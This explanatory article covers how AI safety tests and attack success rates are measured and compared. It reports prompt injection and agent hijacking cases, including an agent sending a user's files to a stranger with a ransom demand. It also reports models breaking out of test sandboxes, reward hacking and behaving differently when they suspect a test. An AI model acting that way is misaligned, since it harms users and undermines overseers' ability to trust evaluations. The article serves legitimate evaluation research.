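# Measuring and comparing AI safety tests and security controls

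## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison needs

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak protections, usually before a developer releases them. Developers of the largest models publish their results in a system card, a safety report that comes out with a new model. Much of the testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully in order to find weaknesses. Most of the results are percentages, which regulators, auditors and customers would like to use to rank systems.

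In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants commands in material an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. An auditor comparing how safe GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are against this attack would find several candidate numbers for Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra withstood OpenAI's automated injection attacks in 99.79% of queries, and it withstood 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-priority instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 curated attacks on a version with safeguards switched on, and the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%.

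Anthropic published its card for Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test.

Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 and OpenAI's 8.5% are the best pair available to compare, since the tester and the number of attempts match, but they don't establish that Opus 5 is four times safer. OpenAI's figure comes from particular attacks, collected in the first quarter and April of 2026, and the auditor would have to confirm that Anthropic's figure comes from the same ones, with comparable safeguards running. There is some reason to doubt that it does. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that when Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, the leader on prompt injection was Google's Gemini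 4 Argon, compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. A score of 2.0% on that test would have beaten Argon's, so either the tracker left Opus 5 out or the test was a different one.

Astra's own numbers don't convert into each other either. A 99.79% defence rate means 0.21% of queries went wrong. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time, well below 8.5%. The number of attempts alone therefore can't explain the gap. Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger, or its scenarios harder.

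### The thing under test

Testers run a configuration, which is the model plus everything else that determines its behaviour in use: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling settings, reasoning effort, tools, safeguards and access tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the word in this sense. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. Asking whether Fable is safer than Mythos therefore means comparing their safeguards and access. Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement for the next version, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

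A model's score can vary widely with the configuration tested. The technology site VentureBeat reported an example from the card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone who quotes a single rate for Opus 4.6 may not realize that it applies to only one configuration.

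Here, a safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model, such as trained refusal, a filter on inputs or outputs, or account monitoring. A security control protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and computer systems from unauthorised access, or keeps an AI agent inside its permitted environment. For example, OpenAI's encryption of Astra's stored weights is a security control, and the classifiers that screen conversations in its products are safeguards. Filters against prompt injection don't fit the definition of a safeguard neatly, because they protect the user from an outside attacker, but developers generally count them as safeguards.

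### Can it, would it, and would anything stop it

Until about 2025 companies could argue that a model was safe to release because it couldn't do anything very dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* in January 2025 that the laboratories were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. That argument no longer holds in cybersecurity. OpenAI puts Astra at its "Critical" level, which means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold, and both need their own tests.

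*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports all three kinds of evaluation for the November 2026 release of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. To measure capability, Anthropic gave the model 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities to rediscover, and it found 89.6% of them. To measure tendency, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), most of them solvable only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model was better at finding bugs and much less likely to break out, so an average of the two results would be meaningless.

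There was less evidence about the safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says that the protection is equally robust. Blocks would fall if the filter had stopped blocking harmless requests, but also if it had started letting harmful ones through. Only people who try hard to get past the filter can tell which happened.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, works on a hybrid approach. Its control evaluations assume that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures, and test whether it succeeds. This avoids having to measure the model's tendency to do so, which is difficult, but a good result then indicates only that the measures work, not whether the model is inclined to defeat them.

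### Four objects that get run together

The question "Which is safer?" can be about a system's behaviour, the strength of its protections, the quality of the test, or the conduct of the company. People often switch between these meanings.

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces separate a model's own behaviour from the protection added to it. Without extra instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused a misaligned outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. OpenAI then added its confirmation policy, which sets out when the model should stop and ask the user, and the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate was therefore about 15 points lower than Sol's without the policy and 5 points lower with it, which is the form users get. Judged by how much harm it removed, the same policy looks excellent on Sol and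 nearly useless on Astra, because Astra caused little harm without it.

Some published figures measure only the protections. Meta's LlamaFirewall, a set of separate guardrails, cut attack success on a public set of 97 agent tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. As VentureBeat pointed out, that result measures the guardrails, and a buyer learns little from it about any model in a real deployment.

Of the things being compared, the quality of a test is the easiest to mistake for something else, such as the number of attacks that succeed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers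 then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks and tried new ones. At its worst, the version trained on PISmith's much larger collection fell to attack in 19 of 40 deliberately difficult tasks, and the RL-Hammer version in 11. With only 40 tasks, chance may explain part of the gap, but the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks. A vendor that advertises thousands of successful test attacks may therefore have found the same few weaknesses repeatedly.

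Company conduct covers what a developer tests, discloses and fixes, and any legal duty to test or audit would apply to it. Claude Mythos 5 is an example of how it can be confused with the other things being compared. Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* read the same card as showing that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks, and complained of "a reassuring headline". Both readings can be right, since a card reports many tests. But the complaint about the headline concerns the company's candour, which an attack success rate can't measure. The weaknesses were disclosed in Anthropic's own card, and critics would have had less evidence to use against a developer that published nothing.

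Even among tests of behaviour, the ranking depends on which behaviour is measured. On Gray Swan's tracker, Google's newest models led on prompt injection, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%.

### Noise and systematic error

Someone choosing between two flats wants to know which has the shorter commute. On several Sunday mornings she times the drive from each flat to her office. Her average time for each flat is an indicator, a number used as a sign of something she can't observe directly, here what living there would be like. The estimand is the exact quantity that the number is meant to estimate, for example the average door-to-door time at eight o'clock on working days.

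Her Sunday timings may agree to within a few minutes. That makes them reliable, because repeating the measurement gives much the same answer. They are still not valid, because they don't measure the weekday commute.

Write *b* for the systematic error, the amount by which Sunday traffic misleads her every time, and σ for the random spread of a single drive. If she averages *n* independent drives, her expected squared error is

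*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Only the second term contains *n*. With a spread of 6 minutes and a Sunday bias of 15, her typical error is 15.1 minutes after nine drives and 15.0 after thirty-six, so four times as many drives reduce it by only a few seconds.

Safety tests go wrong in the same way. If attacks on a system succeed 10% of the time, but the grader (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful) misses three in ten successes, the measured rate will settle at 7%. After 100 trials, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, wide enough to include the true rate. After 10,000, it is half a point, so the range excludes the true rate. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the evaluation had been misconfigured. Running more questions through the same setup would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the scores.

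Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. The tracker's 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra covers 25 scenarios. If each scenario were run once and marked pass or fail, the lowest possible figure above zero would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran every scenario several times or gave partial scores. Extra runs reduce the noise in the results for those 25 scenarios but don't test any new situations.

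The most worrying source of systematic error at present is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, adding more suspicious-looking scenarios does not correct the error.

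Comparing two results can cancel the errors they share. If rush hour adds 15 minutes to both routes, the Sunday drives still rank the flats correctly, but if one route crosses a bridge that jams on weekdays, the errors don't cancel. Two models in one table of one card usually share attacks and graders, so much of the error cancels. Much less cancels across cards, and OpenAI warns that scores from its own earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Even a shared test can be biased against some models. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to get past a model's refusals) to beat earlier GPT models, and it says those models should be expected to score worse on it.

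The auditor with two cards therefore first needs one estimand and one threat model: a statement of who attacks, with what goal, access and resources, and what counts as success. Both systems should then face the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same grader, in the configurations that customers will use. The auditor also needs some check that the remaining errors affect both systems about equally. In the published results of Gray Swan's test, Astra improved on its predecessor (from 27.0% to 8.5%), and so did Opus 5 (from 5.5% to 2.0%), but the auditor can't tell from the cards which of the two is safer against prompt injection.

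### Who is asking, and what evaluators think of their own tools

Demand for such verdicts grew quickly in 2026. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials and companies were already arguing over who should fill that role. Businesses want comparisons too, particularly those that host an open-weight model without a developer's safeguards around it. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't even measure how much a model's responses to prompts vary, which is the most basic reliability question.

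In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds new sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. Mallen is describing a problem with validity and Reuel a problem with reliability, and more data would ease only the reliability problem.

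They all see some value in the tests. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they aren't doing it to serve a long-term goal beyond that task. Conrad Stosz, who works at the research non-profit Transluce and chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has, though he calls transparency "quite poor overall".

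Some of the difficulties come from evaluators' ties to AI companies and from lack of time, rather than from the science. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before release. It cut the scope of its assessment and got only four days. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

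## Attack success rate: what it estimates and when two rates can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that a grader judged an attack to have achieved. A goal might be getting a model to write a phishing email or getting an agent to forward a user's files to a stranger. If testers pursue 200 such goals and the grader counts 30 as achieved, the rate is 15%. That number is hard to dispute as a description of the test, but a claim that one system is safer than another also covers attacks that nobody ran.

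In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) set out what such a claim needs, using a drug trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about this difference because they take the trial's patients to represent future ones. They would reject the comparison if the 65% turned out to be a two-year survival rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often contain a similar mismatch, which is easy to miss because both numbers have the same name.

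### What the rate estimates

Their account makes the threat model more precise by dividing it into three parts. The success criteria determine which responses to a request count as harmful. The distribution of goals determines which harmful requests the attacker makes, and how often. The conditions cover the rest, such as the attacker's access, information and resources. Together these define the estimand, the probability that an attack under those conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution.

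In practice, a grader stands in for the success criteria, and a list of perhaps 100 prompts stands in for the distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two rates comparable if they meet two requirements. First, the estimands must be comparable, so that someone who knew both exactly could draw the conclusion from them. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand, so the grader and the prompts must accurately represent the success criteria and the distribution. A grader that makes more mistakes on one system than on the other violates the second requirement.

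A precise definition can still be a bad one. Their example is a tester who counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would be useless. They note that researchers increasingly question a much more common rule, which treats refusing a harmful request as the same thing as safety.

Putting both systems through the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a developer trains its new model on the prompts of a public test, the new model's score doesn't measure the same thing as the old model's. A comparison can also be fair when the procedures differ. To compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, testers need the same definition of toxic speech but a different set of prompts for each language. Similarly, testers can use different attacks on two AI systems if they choose both by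 the same rule, such as the strongest attack they can find in a week.

### One try or many

The Microsoft team most closely examined mismatches in the number of tries. The one-shot rate is the share of goals the attacker achieves with one response per goal, and the best-of-*K* rate is the share achieved at least once in *K* responses. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time.

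A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the chance that one try at a particular goal succeeds. One try then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, (1 − *p*)ᴷ is about 0.02, so a model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 has a probability of about 0.98 of complying at least once in 392 tries.

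The 392 comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues reported in 2023. Their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method called GCG reached 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues found from the description of the experiment that the testers had collected one response per prompt for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model had then picked the most promising of the 392 for the grader. The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. GCG may still be the weaker method, but comparing these two rates can't show that. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful on a prompt if any of 392 attack variants worked, since GCG already generates 500 variants per prompt.

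Most of an elaborate attack's score might come from repeated tries. To test this, the team used a study by Chu and colleagues that had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 tries worked. The team sent 160 requests from that study, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% (± 4 points), and most of the others below 60%.

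The two studies used different graders, so the five-point difference between 83% and 88% means little. The 83% also depends on a 2023 model and a sampling setting that makes responses unusually varied. Repeating a request may work less often on newer models. Still, given this result, it is reasonable to expect any new attack published with a best-of-50 rate to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request.

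Researchers also confuse the best-of-*K* rate with the success rate of the best single attack. If three attacks each achieve a different 20% of the goals, an attacker who can use all three on every goal achieves 60%, while an attacker who must choose one achieves 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" used for both rates. The best single attack also looks better than it is if the testers picked it using the same prompts they report results on, because some of its lead will be due to luck.

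### What a curve adds to a single rate

The formula applies to a single goal, but a test covers many goals with different chances of success. The best-of-*K* rate for the whole test is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ over the goals, so it depends on how *p* varies across goals as well as on its average.

Suppose that system A always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while system B has a 10% chance of complying with each of the 100 on every try. On a single try, A's rate is 20% and B's is 10%, so B looks twice as safe. After three tries, A is still at 20% and B has reached 27%. B reaches 79% after fifteen tries and more than 99% after fifty. The one-shot and best-of-50 rates are both correct, and a curve of success against the number of attempts shows both, along with the point where the ranking changes. An operator whose service locks an account after two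 failed attempts should prefer B, but A is the better choice if attackers can retry as often as they like.

The shape of a curve also indicates whether a system's failures are concentrated in a few requests, as they are in A, or spread over all of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, gives a small example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). CAISI staff tested an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet by planting five kinds of malicious task in its material. On a single try, the agent carried out the tasks 57% of the time on average. With 25 tries at each attack, the average rose to 80%.

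If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion cases, and the success rate over 25 attempts would be practically 100%. CAISI measured 80%, so the chances must have been very uneven, with some attacks hardly ever working. An auditor who had only the 57% and the formula would have predicted a far worse result, so finding out how a system holds up under repeated attack requires repeating the attacks.

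### What the prompts ask for

Even if the tries are counted correctly, an attack success rate is misleading when the prompts aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of use that large AI companies prohibit. With no jailbreak, Llama 2 7B Chat complied on the first try with 31% of the requests and Vicuna 7B with 52%, and in some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some weren't harmful, which is a simpler explanation for the high rates than the models having almost no protection. For instance, the adult content category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no company's policy could reasonably forbid.

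Chouldechova and colleagues then checked each request in the category of political activities. Chu's team had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests, might violate it for seven, and clearly would not for two. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups of voters. A model may answer yes and request details without producing any material, and the grader may still record a success. Llama 3, whose answers Chu's team gave as examples, refused the one clearly prohibited request. A model that refused that request and answered the other nine would have a 90% attack success rate without clearly violating the policy.

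The split into one, seven and two is the team's own reading. A stricter reader could classify several borderline cases differently, because OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited not only campaigning but also "facilitating" it, which is a broad term. But even the strictest reader would struggle to call the last two violations. Anyone with the prompts and the policy can repeat the check in an afternoon.

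Rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across them. If a model complies with 60% of requests about hate speech and 30% of requests about crime, the hate speech requests may have been milder. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category matched what users ask for, but only the companies that run the services see those requests, so outside testers have to guess.

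### When an agent counts as hijacked

With agents, testers can check what the system did instead of judging what it wrote. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich. An agent counts as hijacked (CAISI's word for a successful prompt injection) if it completes the malicious task that the attacker planted. Checking whether an email went to the attacker, for example, takes less judgement than grading a written response.

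Evaluators still have to decide how much of a task the agent must finish for the attack to count as a success. In the most elaborate of CAISI's five tasks, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. An agent that only sent the files would not have completed the task, even though the attacker would have the files. In its newer tests, CAISI records whether an agent completed the malicious task partially or fully.

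Partial credit can mislead in the other direction. ExploitBench, which tests what a model can do as an attacker, gives credit for 16 stages on the way to taking control of a program. TechInformed reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% in tests in July 2026, ahead of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. Kimi K3 managed to run code of its own choosing on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Someone who saw only the 32% might conclude that Kimi K3 can carry out about a third of such attacks.

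Test reports on agents also contain best-of-*K* rates that are hard to recognize as such. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks "at least once". GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The newspaper points out that the tests were not identical. For the rates to be comparable, the number of tries would also have to match, because a model is more likely to complete a scenario at least once in twenty tries than in two.

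An average over several malicious tasks doesn't show which attacks succeeded or how much harm they would do. The 57% in CAISI's early test combines results for sending a harmless email to a stranger, carrying out the ransom scheme, and running a malicious script. CAISI found that the script attack worked often and would do serious damage, while attacks that stole large amounts of data worked less often but would also be very harmful. An agent that sends harmless emails could score the same 57% as one that runs malicious scripts.

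### The US government's comparisons

CAISI has also compared named Chinese and American models, and people may well use the results to choose a model. In September 2025, it reported on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates", which gave readers some reason to check the design before accepting the result.

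Much of the design is sound. The requests were openly malicious, which avoids the problem with the dating apps. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials in a simulated environment, and testers can check such acts directly. CAISI based both headline figures on DeepSeek's most secure model, which if anything favors DeepSeek. Grading errors are also very unlikely to have turned equal rates into 94% and 8%.

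The "12 times" figure is less solid because the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind it, and the ratio between two success rates shrinks as attempts increase. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives the rates for one malicious task, stealing two-factor login codes, as 37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 4% for the American models. If those are one-shot rates, the ratio is about nine to one. With ten independent tries at the same odds, the rates would be 99% and 34%, or about three to one. With fifty, they would be 100% and 87%. DeepSeek does worse in each case, but "12 times" can be correct for only one number of attempts.

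The 8% has a different limitation: it measures resistance to a common technique, which the American developers may have trained their models against. In CAISI's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model and reached 81% on tasks they had set aside for testing. Tailored attacks on the American models in the DeepSeek comparison might also have raised the 8% a good deal, which would have narrowed the gap because R1-0528 was already at 94%. CAISI's figures support the conclusion that in 2025 an attacker with a common jailbreak would have succeeded far more often against R1-0528 than against its American rivals, but they don't show how the models compare against an attacker willing to tailor attacks to each one.

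For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model and picked the best one for each combination of malicious task and route (an email, a calendar event or a document). It then measured those attacks on a separate set of scenarios, so a lucky run during selection couldn't inflate the result. The final attacks may have differed between models, but CAISI chose them all by the same rule. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

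CAISI then ran an automated search for new attacks on each model. It plotted the success rate of the best attack against the number of candidates tried, showing the median and spread of five runs. GLM-5.2 resisted the search better than the other open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) but less well than the American closed ones. The search therefore found weaknesses in GLM-5.2 that the public attacks, with a success rate of zero, had missed. However, it covered only one malicious task and one route, which is a narrow basis for ranking models in general. The curve also differs from a best-of-*K* curve. Its horizontal axis counts different attacks, each of which may build on earlier ones, so the formula for independent tries doesn't apply.

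The same assessment includes misuse tests, whose results depend on the choice of goals. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and gave each a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When CAISI asked it to develop working exploits as an agent, without an openly malicious framing, it never refused in the ten tasks. Clearly malicious requests make a cleaner test, but they are also the easiest to recognise and refuse. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained and found that jailbreaks often reduced it, which a count of compliant answers would not have shown.

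Whether the estimands match depends on which configurations CAISI ran. In these security and misuse tests, the American closed models had their developers' safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models ran on CAISI's own servers with no added filters, as they would for someone who downloads them. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own machines, but it may not be for a customer of Z.ai's hosted service, where CAISI warns that results could differ.

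CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so the misuse figures for these models are a lower bound. This matters less for hijacking, because the person running the agent is the victim and has no reason to weaken the model. The hijacking results are therefore safer to compare between open and closed models.

Several of CAISI's other comparisons measure capability, not protection. In the tests of Kimi K3, for example, CAISI ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled. These comparisons still show why it matters who picks the test items. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its V4 Pro, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on its own benchmarks CAISI found it level with a model released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could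 not have picked them for their results. Developers who publish attack success rates could easily commit to their prompts in advance too.

### Looking for flaws instead of measuring

Many red teamers would reply that they aren't trying to measure anything. They look for flaws so that developers can fix them, and one working attack is enough to refute a claim that a system can't be hijacked. Finding that attack doesn't require a distribution of goals or a fixed number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and say their argument applies to red teaming only when someone turns the results into rates that people might compare.

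The same exercise is often used both to find flaws and to compare models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. The contest was therefore very successful as a search for flaws, but "at least one success" rates all 13 models the same. With more than 19,000 attempts per model on average, it is a best-of-*K* result with a very large *K*.

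CAISI also reported that the number of successful attacks people found differed sharply between models, and suggested that such results could help users choose between them. That use treats the counts as measurements of the models' robustness, but if contestants put more skill or effort into attacking some models than others, the counts partly reflect that. After the contest, the organisers tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, and the reverse was much less common. Unequal effort alone wouldn't easily produce this pattern, so the pattern is better evidence for a ranking than the counts are.

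## What a clean test result proves: sample size and rare failures

No prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and none of CAISI's 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. These results show only how high the true failure rates might be, not that they are 0%. A system that fails once in every thousand attempts, on average, would still get through 129 attempts without a failure 88% of the time.

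Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on one trial, where a failure is a harmful response or a successful attack. If the trials are independent, the system gets through *n* of them without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05.

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −*np* ≈ −3, or

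*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is 2.3%. The "95%" means that if testers used this method on many systems, the bound would fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of cases. The chance that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

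*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to the sizes of eight published test suites. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is easy to redo. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model with no failures on it has a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, would give 0.14%, or one in 701. One failure in 520 raises the bound only to about 0.9%.

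Whether a 0.14% failure rate is good enough depends on how many such requests the system will get. A million requests a day would mean 1,400 daily failures at that rate. The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same population as the test prompts, and only to what the grader counts as a failure.

### Showing that two systems differ

If two systems both finish AdvBench without a failure, they have the same bound, and the auditor has learned nothing about which is safer. Comparing them takes far more prompts than bounding either one. Suppose that the old version of a model fails on 1% of prompts and the new version on 0.5%. The power of a test is the chance that it detects such a difference. For a given power, each version needs roughly

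*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The constant *z*₁ is 1.645 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring an improvement when there is none, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The result is about 3,679 prompts per version. A tester who wants to detect a change in either direction needs about 4,670.

The comparison needs so many prompts because failures are rare. In 3,679 prompts, the old version would fail about 37 times and the new one about 18, while chance alone typically moves the difference by about 7. On AdvBench, the expected counts are five and three, which are too close to tell apart reliably. Kaur simulated the comparison and found a power of 23% for AdvBench and 59% for the 2,100 questions. None of the eight suites reached 80%. Detecting a halving of a 0.1% failure rate would take about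 37,000 prompts per version, ten times as many.

A developer can have good evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that the rate has halved since the last version. Safety reports make the second claim more often.

### How much a clean sheet should change anyone's mind

A confidence bound identifies the failure rates that would make a clean result unlikely, but not how much more the auditor should trust the system than she did before the test. To work that out, Kaur starts with the chance that an unsafe system would pass every prompt, which is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If unsafe means failing on 1% of prompts, the chance is 0.5% on AdvBench. If it means 0.1%, the chance is 59% on AdvBench and 73% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Getting the chance below 5% takes 299 prompts for a 1% failure rate and about 3,000 for a 0.1% rate.

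Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and the name is easy to misread. The 59% is the chance that an unsafe system gets a clean sheet, not the chance that a system with a clean sheet is unsafe. To get from one to the other, the auditor also needs to know how often an acceptable system would get a clean sheet. The ratio of the two chances is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ,

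where *p*ᵤ is the failure rate of an unsafe system and *p*ₛ that of an acceptable one. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds.

A clean test result is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones, which are often the failures that worry people most. Suppose an auditor thinks a system is equally likely to fail on 0.1% of prompts or on 0.05%, and the system then passes all 520 AdvBench prompts. A system with the higher failure rate would do so 59% of the time and one with the lower rate 77% of the time, so Λ, the ratio of these probabilities, is 0.77. The probability that the system has the higher rate therefore drops from 50% to 44%. If the two candidate rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower that probability from 50% to 7%.

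How small Λ should be depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule is to release the system when the odds that it is unsafe are lower than the harm from an unnecessary delay divided by the harm from an unsafe release. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay, Λ must be 0.01 or less. Reaching that level takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, about 9,200 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 92,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

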